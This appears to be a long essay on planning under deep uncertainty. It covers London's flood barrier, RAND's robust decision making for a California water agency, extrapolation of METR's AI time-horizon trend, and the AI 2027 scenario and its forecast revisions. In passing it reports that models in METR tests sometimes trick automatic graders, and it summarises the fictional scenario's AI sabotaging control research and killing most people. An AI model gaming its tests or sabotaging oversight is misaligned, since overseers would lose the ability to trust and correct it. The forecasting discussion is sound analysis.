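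Barrier closures are even noisier. Operators closed the barrier 50 times in 2013–14, more than a fifth of all closures since 1982, because heavy rain had swollen the river while surges came in from the sea. The hydrologist Hannah Cloke told PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* that nobody had planned for so many closures and that it could easily happen again. She wants the agency to choose an option before 2040. One extreme winter does not establish a trend, but planners can learn from it how many closures the barrier may have to handle.

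In August 2026 the plan seemed at risk of leaving too little time to replace the barrier. Senior agency officials had told ministers that it might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates were closing more often than expected, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Greenwich Wire (2026). They expected 50 closures a year by 2035. A new barrier could cost at least £20 billion and take up to 30 years to build. If it took 30 years, work would have to start between 2020 and 2030, but the published plan has the agency choosing an option by 2040. Even if the work took only 20 years, a barrier chosen in 2040 would not be ready until 2060. The agency has said publicly that it is assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier, but its published date is still 2070.

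The threshold in this case appears to be wear rather than the height of a surge. A defence can become inadequate for several reasons, and the earliest one sets the decision point. A trigger is also of little use unless someone has the authority and money to act on it. Raising the western walls would relieve the barrier by letting higher tides through, but the estuary's walls and embankments have more than 3,000 owners, and Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, reports doubts inside the agency about whether the work is feasible. No one has yet assigned the money for a new barrier.

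Planners can shorten the remaining lead time by doing some of the work early. Suppose that design, permissions and buying land take 15 of the 25 years in the illustrative case, and construction takes only ten. They could begin the preparations at 60 cm and, even if the rate of rise had doubled to 16 mm a year, wait until 84 cm before committing to construction, which is the expensive part. Designs and permissions can go out of date, but preparing early still costs much less than building a barrier 25 years early. The Environment Agency is already doing something similar by trying to secure land for barriers it may never build.

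## A California water agency that tested its plan against many futures

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which sells water wholesale and treats wastewater in a fast-growing region east of Los Angeles, had no single measurement to guide its decisions, whereas London's planners can tie most of theirs to the height of the water. The agency's supply depended on rainfall, how much of the rain reached the aquifers, imported water and the progress of its own projects, and any of these could fall short alone or in combination. Researchers at RAND helped the agency work out which combinations it should worry about, using robust decision making, a method that starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails.

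### A plan for the old climate

In 2005 the agency got slightly more than half its water from local groundwater and a third from imports. Over the next 25 years it planned to use 75% more groundwater and, by 2025, to recycle about 70,000 acre-feet (86 million cubic metres) of wastewater a year, more than six times as much as before, according to RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008). The agency had checked this plan against nine scenarios, but Stratus Consulting's *Climate Change and Water Utility Planning* (2015), a set of case studies, notes that none of them included climate change.

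The US National Science Foundation paid for a study to fill that gap. RAND's team simulated the region with WEAP, a program from the Stockholm Environment Institute that balances the water entering an area against the water people use and store. Scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research combined projections from 21 global climate models. In the combined projections, average summer temperatures in the Southwest were almost certain to rise by 2030, by between 0.1 and 2°C, while winter precipitation could rise by about 10% but was more likely to fall, by up to 20%. The scientists then generated hundreds of possible weather sequences for the agency's area. *Developing and Applying Uncertain Global Climate Change Projections for Regional Water Management* (Groves, Yates and Tebaldi, 2008) describes the technique, which keeps many of the statistical patterns in the local weather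 record.

The team also varied other assumptions: when the agency would reach its recycling and groundwater goals, how much rain would percolate into the aquifers, how much water new housing would need, how much climate change would reduce imports, and what everything would cost. It drew a sample of 200 futures that covered the ranges efficiently, because running every combination is rarely practical. Six factors with five values each would make 15,625 futures.

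For each future they added the cost of supplying water to the cost of any shortages. They priced a shortage at what the agency would probably pay for extra imported water in a drought, about 2.5 times the normal import price. The agency counted its plan as a failure if the total was at least 20% above the cost it expected under its planning assumptions. The threshold was $3.75 billion over 35 years, with later costs discounted to present value. In one future, supply cost $3.4 billion and shortages another $1.9 billion.

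The plan exceeded the ceiling in nearly 120 of the 200 futures. The team had sampled only futures with declining precipitation, because simulations had already confirmed that the plan did well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter. The result therefore does not mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

### What the failures had in common

Managers can't tell from a count of failures which conditions to watch for, so the team used scenario discovery, a statistical search for the conditions that separate failures from successes. A common algorithm starts with all the simulated futures and repeatedly removes a small group at one end of a factor's range, such as the futures with the most rain. Each time, it chooses the removal that leaves the highest share of failures. The analyst has to decide when to stop. Suppose the plan fails in 120 futures, and the remaining conditions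 cover 80 futures, 72 of them failures. A manager who sees these conditions can be fairly sure of trouble, but the conditions miss the other 48 failures. Stopping earlier would give looser conditions, which would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) reports that three of the six uncertain factors explained the high costs. The plan was in danger only if precipitation fell by at least 10%, the amount percolating into the aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change hurt imports more than expected, all together. This is probably because the agency's sources can replace one another. If local rain fails, the agency can buy more imported water, and if imports fail, it can pump more from a basin that is still refilling.

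The researchers built their scenario, a dry future with poor imports and poor percolation, from the conditions that make the plan fail, so it was bound to be relevant. Shell's planners worked in the opposite order, first describing possible worlds and then asking what each would mean for the company.

Stratus Consulting's case study traces the three conditions to an analysis of the agency's original nine scenarios. It reports that when the researchers widened the analysis to more than 2,000 futures, they could not identify a small set of key threats. RAND's own publications base the three conditions on the 200 sampled futures. Either way, a complicated plan may not have a simple weakness, and a short list of conditions may partly reflect how narrowly the analysts looked.

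### Acting now or on a signal

The agency then asked which remedies it should start immediately and which could wait. It could store more surplus water from wet years, reach its recycling goals sooner, refill the aquifers with more recycled water, capture more storm water, or help customers use less. The team built eight amended plans from these measures. In the four static plans, the agency would add some of the measures now and change nothing until 2040. In the four adaptive plans, it would add fewer measures now, or none, and track its reserve, the gap between available supply and demand. If the reserve's five-year average fell below a set level, the agency would add more efficiency measures and capture more storm water.

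Adding only this monitoring rule to the original near-term actions cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. Adding every measure from the start removed almost all of them. The agency chose to combine the monitoring rule with faster recycling and more storage for dry years, which left 25 failures.

Most of the improvement came from a promise to act later, which the agency always keeps in the simulation. A real agency might find that its board refuses the money, or that a signal averaged over five years comes too late, which are the problems London now has with its barrier. The choice among the amended plans was also rough, because nobody had good cost data and Lempert and colleagues instead ranked the plans by how hard they would be to carry out. The reduction from about 30 failures to 25 is small enough that a different sample might have changed it. But the agency had another reason to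 act early. It expected many local measures to be cheaper than future imports, so moving faster could save money, though it might use up staff time and political goodwill.

### Predict, then act, and the reverse

Most quantitative planning follows an order that Lempert and colleagues call "predict-then-act". Analysts gather the evidence into a best estimate of the future, with or without probabilities, and then recommend the plan that does best if the estimate is right. This works well when the prediction is accurate and nobody disputes it. Otherwise people argue about the prediction instead of the plan, or they trust it too much. Robust decision making reverses the order:

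1. The people involved agree on their goals, the options and the main uncertainties, and propose a plan, often the one they already have.
2. Analysts run the plan through hundreds or thousands of futures.
3. They search the results for the conditions in which it fails.
4. Everyone considers amendments that would help under those conditions and whether they are worth their cost.
5. The analysts test the amended plan in the same way, and the cycle continues until the participants settle on a plan.

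Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as better decisions instead of better predictions. The computer model is still just as important, but analysts use it to find out what follows from each set of assumptions, without first having to establish which set is correct.

The Inland Empire study compared the two approaches. When the researchers attached probabilities to the climate projections, the existing plan had only a 7% chance of a shortage, provided the agency met its recycling and groundwater goals. Participants rejected this method early on because they did not believe the probabilities. The 7% is consistent with the 120 failures in 200 because it includes wetter futures and assumes that the agency's own projects succeed. But a manager who saw only the 7% would have had little reason to look for ways the plan could fail.

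A decision about terrorism insurance shows how much a single assumption can matter. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and Congress promised to compensate them for very large losses. When the guarantee came up for renewal in 2007, legislators wanted to know whether it saved taxpayers money. That depended on how much a future Congress would pay to uninsured owners after an attack. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed it would pay nothing and concluded that the guarantee was expensive. RAND's analysts let the share vary from 0 to 100%, along with 16 other factors, and found that the guarantee saved money over a very wide range of assumptions. If the two government bodies had assumed almost any level of compensation above zero, they would have reached the opposite conclusion. Congress renewed the guarantee.

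### Regret and the rules for choosing

The agency's cost ceiling is the same in every future. A planner may prefer to judge a plan against what was achievable, since even the best plan is expensive in a terrible drought. Regret does this. For a plan s and a future f:

regret(s, f) = best payoff in f − payoff of s in f

The best payoff is the payoff of the available plan that does best in that future. If the payoffs are costs, a plan's regret is its cost minus the lowest cost of any available plan in that future. The invented example below gives costs in billions of dollars, with regret in brackets.

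| Plan | Mild future | Dry future | Severe future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing plan | 3.0 (0) | 3.6 (0.2) | 5.4 (1.7) | 1.7 |
| Add measures on a signal | 3.2 (0.2) | 3.4 (0) | 4.0 (0.3) | 0.3 |
| Build everything now | 3.6 (0.6) | 3.6 (0.2) | 3.7 (0) | 0.6 |

Under minimax regret, a planner chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Here, that plan is to add measures when a signal appears, which never costs more than $0.3 billion above the best choice. A planner who looked only at worst-case cost would instead build everything now, because that plan never costs more than $3.7 billion. The rules lead to different plans because building everything does well in the severe future but wastes $0.6 billion in the mild one, and that waste affects only the regret calculation.

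Another approach is to set a minimum standard and choose the plan that meets it in the most futures. The Inland Empire study compared its plans this way. With a cost ceiling of $3.75 billion, building everything passes in all three futures and the other plans each pass in two. With a ceiling of $3.5 billion, adding measures on a signal passes in two futures, keeping the existing plan passes in one, and building everything passes in none. Which plan does best depends on the ceiling, so the ceiling needs its own justification, such as a legal duty or a budget limit. The rule also doesn't account for the size of a failure, so a cost of $3.76 billion counts the same as one of $5.3 billion.

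Someone who had probabilities for the three futures could compare the plans' average costs. If the chances are 80%, 15% and 5%, keeping the existing plan is cheapest, at $3.21 billion against $3.27 billion for acting on a signal. At 60%, 25% and 15%, acting on a signal is cheaper, at $3.37 billion against $3.51 billion. Analysts can also work backwards to find which probabilities would favor each plan. If the dry future has a 15% chance, keeping the existing plan is cheaper on average only when the severe future's chance is below about 9%. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above or below 9%.

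### Whether the choice of futures decides the answer

The failure rate depends on which futures the analysts include. If the Inland Empire team had added 100 wetter futures in which the plan succeeded, the rate would have dropped from 60% to 40% without any change in the plan or the climate. The ranking of the plans would have stayed the same if every plan succeeded in the added futures, and the three dangerous conditions would not have changed much. But a lopsided sample can also distort the ranking. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used 15 national planning scenarios to decide what capabilities it needed, that 12 of them were about terrorism, and that the resulting list favoured that threat.

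Their remedy is to choose the dimensions of the sample before choosing the cases. For each class of AI threat, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or a loss of control over AI, they took three yes-or-no distinctions, such as whether the harm was intended, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This makes the bias easier to see but doesn't remove it, since somebody still picks the dimensions. Analysts can also use a computer to search for futures that would overturn their conclusion. Revising the sample as knowledge improves is at least as important. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency's *Integrated Water Resources Plan* (2016), for which the agency worked with RAND again, used 106 climate scenarios that showed no clear trend in precipitation. A sample that included only declining precipitation would have left out much of that range.

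A related criticism is that people who treat all futures equally are still assigning probabilities, but without defending them. Suppose planners know that severe droughts will come on average every 5 to 20 years. Two ways of sampling that range both look neutral but give different results. If planners sample the interval evenly, a third of their futures have a drought at least once a decade on average. If they sample the yearly frequency evenly, from 5% to 20%, two-thirds do.

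I think this criticism is right about counts and less damaging to the rest of the method.

A plan fails under the same conditions no matter how often they appear in the sample, and planners can assign their own probabilities to those conditions afterwards, as in the 9% calculation. The criticism does apply whenever someone picks a plan because it fails in 25 futures instead of 30.

### When a far-fetched case decides

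Minimax regret does not depend on counting futures, but one extreme future can decide which plan it recommends. If the invented example included a future in which imports stop for a decade, keeping the existing plan might cost $9 billion there, acting on a signal $7 billion and building everything now $5 billion. The largest regret from acting on a signal would rise from $0.3 billion to $2 billion, while that from building everything would stay at $0.6 billion, so the rule would now recommend building everything. It would do so whether the chance of such a decade was one in ten or one in a million. Regret also depends on which plans are compared. Adding an option that does far better than the rest in one future raises the regret of every other plan in that future, even if nobody would choose the new option.

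Planners can use extreme futures to find out where a plan breaks without basing their choice of plan on them, as London's planners did with their worst-case water level. This is better than the usual answer, which is to consider only plausible futures, because deciding what is plausible is itself a rough judgement of probability. In the experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues, people asked for plausible values gave ranges not much wider than people asked for probable ones. Counting how often each plan meets a minimum standard also limits the influence of extremes, since a future in which every plan fails does not change their ranking.

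These difficulties matter less if different rules favour the same measures. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities for handling AI crises and ranked them under five decision rules. Getting institutions to mobilise and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Getting institutions to mobilise met that standard in just 4% of scenarios. If the agreement held up, a government could start on the shared priorities before settling how much risk it was willing to take. The evidence is limited so far, because the researchers did the rating themselves, covered only 13 of 65 capabilities and gave each at most two ratings. Agreement between rules also doesn't settle whether planners should give up probabilities, a question that people who plan for AI also dispute.

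The California Department of Water Resources found that the method also needed more money, time and technical skill than ordinary scenario planning. The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, a large wholesaler, ran its 2010 plan through many thousands of cases and found that climate change alone did not make the plan fail, but climate change combined with faster growth in demand could. Stratus Consulting reports that Metropolitan managed this fairly easily because it had spent decades building its simulation models, and that starting from scratch would have cost a great deal. Metropolitan has kept using such methods, and RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes a further test of its 2015 plan, completed in early 2020.

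Lempert and colleagues say that the Inland Empire analysis helped build agreement, even among ratepayers who doubted climate change. They developed the method, so they are not neutral judges of it. Richard Atwater, the agency's former general manager, credited the decision-making process and thought the choice of analytic tool did not matter.

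## Extending a trend: the length of software tasks AI can finish

Engineers understand how rain, aquifers and pipelines interact well enough for a water agency to simulate its supply, but nobody has a comparable model of AI progress. Planners have measurements of what AI could do on past dates, and the simplest way to use them is to extend the trend. The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the software tasks AI systems can finish.

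### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can grade as pass or fail, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. The geometric mean gives very slow times less influence than an ordinary average would. For times of one hour and four hours, it is two hours instead of two and a half. Where METR has no usable times, experts or its own researchers estimate the length. Each AI attempts each task six to eight times.

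METR fits a curve to the results. The formula that METR (2026) gives in a note on its method can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h is the AI's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An AI with a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 would succeed at 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 1.2 hours. These numbers are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 model, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

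The horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, and an AI usually finishes them several times faster. The people METR times are new to the task, so an employee who knew the code would need less time. An AI's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon does not mean it has an even chance at each one. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

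The horizon has risen steeply. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (which powered the first ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but the more recent pace is about every four months.

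METR updated its earlier work in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but AI remains weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

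### From four minutes to 12 hours

The Government Office for Science, summarising METR's data, reports that the length of software tasks AI can finish rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That 180-fold increase is about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one about every three months.

This result depends heavily on which two points are compared. GPT-4 had already reached 4 minutes in March 2023. Counting from then, the same 7.5 doublings took 35 months, or 4.7 months each. The 12-hour estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. At 5.3 hours, the doubling time since March 2024 would be 3.6 months, and at 66 hours it would be 2.3 months. A line fitted to many models, like METR's, is less sensitive to any one of them.

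To extend the trend, a planner multiplies the latest horizon by two for every doubling time that passes:

horizon after m months = 12 hours × 2^(m / doubling time)

| Date | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | 192 hours | 96 hours | 39 hours |
| February 2028 | 3,072 hours | 768 hours | 129 hours |
| February 2030 | 786,432 hours | 49,152 hours | 1,391 hours |

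The fastest and slowest projections differ by a factor of five after one year and by a factor of more than 500 after four. At the fastest rate, the horizon would reach a month of work (167 hours) in early 2027 and a year of work (about 2,000 hours) around the end of 2027. At the slowest rate, it would reach a month of work in spring 2028 and a year of work in the middle of 2030.

In the fastest projection, AI can complete tasks by 2030 that would take one person almost 400 years. It is hard to say what such a task would be, because METR counts only coherent work that people can't trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems, for example, are still one-hour tasks. Few projects that take centuries of labour are a single task in this sense.

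### Tasks too long to measure

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes. The collection that produced the 12-hour figure had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once, which left very few hard tasks for measuring the limit of its ability.

Long tasks are also expensive to time. After enlarging its collection in January, METR (2026) had human times for only five of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. METR found that four in five such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Because of these errors, the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated, which raises the measured horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but it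 could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

The choice of curve also affects the estimate. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and without them the curve became steeper and crossed the 50% mark earlier. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the collection, lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.

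A gap between public and private tasks can be a sign that a model saw the answers in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the tasks. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine learning problems in which the AI has to improve a result as far as it can, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong at that kind of work. METR suspects that the drop merely shows how much a few tasks can affect the measurement.

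Other benchmarks have the same weaknesses. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score too high for the test to separate them. A trend spanning several generations of tests therefore depends on how well each new test matches the one before it. They also found that training data has contaminated many widely used benchmarks. In METR's tests, models sometimes trick the automatic marking without doing the work, so staff review suspicious attempts by hand.

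### Whether the line describes real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports an internal study that estimated how often the company's coding agents complete its own researchers' tasks unaided. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

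Fitting METR's curve to those four percentages gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This estimate is rough because it treats every task as being in the middle of its band. Still, the October horizon on real work is well below the 12 hours METR had measured on its own tasks eight months earlier. The real-work horizon doubled about every five months, perhaps a little more slowly than METR's.

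The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict, so the gap is widening. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further, arguing that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR acknowledges that none of its tasks involve working with others and that few penalize mistakes.

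These objections affect the level of the trend line more than its slope. If real work were always five times harder for AI than METR's tasks, every horizon would be five times too long but the doubling time would be correct. The slope is wrong only if this gap in difficulty changes, and there is a reason to expect that. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. AI therefore probably improves faster on tests that a computer can mark than on the rest of a job.

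### When the causes change

The slope can also change when the causes of progress change, and AI's contribution to research may be growing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because of AI's help. Some forecasters therefore expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially, while others think shortages of chips, power or data will slow it down.

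The past data can't show whether or when the trend will slow. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a certain date. It does not use an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because the early part of an S looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. A slowdown one year away would look the same on today's chart as one 20 years away.

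### How earlier forecasts turned out

Epoch AI scored a survey in which 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Many of them followed AI closely, and half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
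| Cybench, professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, and Epoch AI attributes part of it to people who reasoned that the test was hard instead of extending its trend. But extending the trend failed for revenue. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even a tripling from the true starting point of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Trend lines also don't account for maximum scores. Some people forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest that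 its tasks allow.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate in their forecasts than those who expected it later. The survey is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because all 421 people forecast the same year, and unusually fast progress that year would make most of their forecasts too low.

Cotra came third in the survey. Her next forecast, in January 2026, put the year-end time horizon somewhat above the long-run trend, but by March she considered that estimate much too low.

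The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer record and a different pattern of errors. It has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Most of the predictions cover a single year, and many of the misses were predictions made too early. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. That was a miss in 2019, but chips were central to American export controls by 2022. A 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model also failed after a year and later came true. With half credit for partial hits, the forecasts up to 2024 scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, and 38% on both geopolitics and investment, though those last two categories had only four forecasts each.

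Overall, forecasters underestimated sales and some technical progress, but expected public concern, business deals and government action too early. A planner can't correct for both errors with one adjustment. Someone who doubles every estimate of AI's ability because past estimates were low should not also assume that laws will arrive sooner.

### Turning the line into a trigger

London's flood planners subtract the rise they expect during construction from the level at which the defences fail. The same calculation works for something that grows exponentially, except that the planner divides instead of subtracting:

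starting level = threshold / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

Suppose a company wants new software review procedures in place before AI can finish month-long tasks, and needs 12 months to introduce them. The company should start when the horizon reaches 51 hours if it doubles every seven months, 21 hours if it doubles every four months, or 10 hours if it doubles every three months. Opus 4.6 had already passed 10 hours in February 2026. The other two levels are above 16 hours, where METR warned that its tasks had stopped giving reliable measurements, so the company would need another indicator, such as the success rate of agents on its own past projects. Sarma and colleagues also recommend tracking several imperfect signals and checking them more than once a year.

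The recent rate is a sensible default, and anyone who departs from it should be able to name the cause that will change. But the rate doesn't include the chance that it will persist, or how long companies take to use what AI can do. The company can still compare the risks of preparing too early and too late. If it starts when the horizon reaches 10 hours and the horizon then doubles only every seven months, the procedures will be ready 16 months early. If it waits until the horizon reaches 51 hours and the horizon then doubles every three months, they will be ready seven months late. Which mistake is worse depends on the procedures and on what could go wrong without them.

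## AI 2027, a dated scenario and its revisions

A trend line like METR's gives a task length for each date but doesn't describe what companies, governments and AI systems would be doing by then. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario that fills in those events. The group has revised its forecasts several times since, first to later dates and then back to 2027.

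*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In early 2026 its AI makes AI software improve 1.5 times as fast as people could alone. In early 2027 the AI is close to automating coding completely, and China steals the company's best model. The AI then helps to build better versions of itself, a runaway process that forecasters call an intelligence explosion, and within about a year it is far better than the best people at every kind of mental work. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company races on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, which gives it enough time to build an AI that does what its makers want.

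### Why the story is set in 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the project, and the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024. Lifland explains in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that many people talked about AI taking over but few had worked out what that would look like. The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped it and began again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

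Lifland wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, though every added detail makes a story less probable. He recalls giving only a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI has in the story. Choosing the most likely event at every step would have produced a story with no shocks. If a shocking event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any one month is that nothing happens, but the chance of at least one shock in two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or 52%. Lifland thinks the team should have included more shocks.

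When work on *AI 2027* began, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027. The project defines AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By the time the scenario was published, his median was 2028, and other team members expected AGI later still. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year, "and because it would be annoying to change", Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

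The most likely year for AGI to arrive can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 17% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 14% in 2029 and 49% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is 22%, and the median is in 2029. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean about a one in five chance that events go at least that fast.

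Many readers took *AI 2027* as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. It had seemed close to fortune-telling to the editor of a Japanese technology site, 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. The US vice-president, JD Vance, brought it up in an interview about the AI race with China, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed it as science fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). AI Futures Project's *About Us* thanks Marcus, among others, for reviewing the text. The team was partly responsible for the misreading, since it named the story after a year and called predictive accuracy its goal. In November 2025 it added a note saying that 2027 had been the year it thought most likely and that its median estimates were somewhat later.

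### Later dates, then earlier ones

In 2025, the pseudonymous critic titotal criticized the forecasting models that the project had used to support its date. One model extended METR's time horizon and let each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, because the doubling times add up to ten times the first one. The AI's starting ability therefore hardly matters. An AI with a one-hour horizon would reach a year of work in 31 months. Starting from one minute would add only about six months, compared with 27 months if the doubling time were constant. titotal's main objection was that the early date came more from the assumed shape of the curve than from the data.

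The project defends the assumed acceleration by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point grow without limit. That argument doesn't settle when the acceleration starts, and the forecast depends heavily on the timing. In December 2025 Kokotajlo calculated that if the horizon instead kept doubling at a steady rate, the automation of coding would come five years later, in 2034. Lifland had already conceded some of titotal's other points, including that a graph the project had shared misrepresented its model's typical output.

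AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the project's earlier models in December and puts the median for full automation of coding about three to five years later. With Lifland's median settings, the most aggressive old version gave January 2027 and the new one gave December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The old model assumed that an AI which doubled the pace of research would double the pace of progress for as long as it was in use, but ideas get harder to find, so the same effort yields less over time. The old model also had a bug that exaggerated how much early AI would help. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and new parameter estimates each added about a year. The team attributes most of the shift to better modelling and less of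 it to new evidence.

Several newspapers reported this as a delay from 2027 to the 2030s, but they had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median from the new model. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) corrects this mistake. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

By April 2026 the forecasts were moving back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than keep its human software engineers, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two main reasons. He now thought that the time horizon was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough to lower the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success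 rate, from three years of work to one.

These changes shorten the forecast by 25 months even in a simple calculation that assumes steady doubling. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. Reaching three years of work (6,000 hours) takes 12.3 doublings, or 68 months at the old rate. Reaching one year takes 10.7 doublings, or 43 months at the new rate. That puts the date at September 2029, which is more than a year after Kokotajlo's median because his model also allows progress to accelerate.

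| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

### The August model, step by step

In August the team added a method that doesn't rely on task length. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1:

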